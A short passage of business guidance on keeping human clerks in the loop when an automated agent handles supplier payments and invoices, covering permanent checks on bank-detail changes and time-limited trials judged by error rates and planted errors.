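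Some work should stay under close supervision permanently. A person should confirm every change to a supplier's bank details, for example, because a mistake could send many later payments to a criminal. This arrangement is fine if the company calls it checking and gives the clerks enough time to do it.

Before a trial starts, the company should write down when it will end, what evidence to collect and what result would justify a change, so that the trial doesn't become permanent by accident. For instance, the company might let matching invoices go into the daily batch if the error rate is low and the clerks catch nearly all the planted errors. If the end date passes and nobody has recorded the corrections or reviewed the agent's permissions, the clerks are still doing their old job under a new title.
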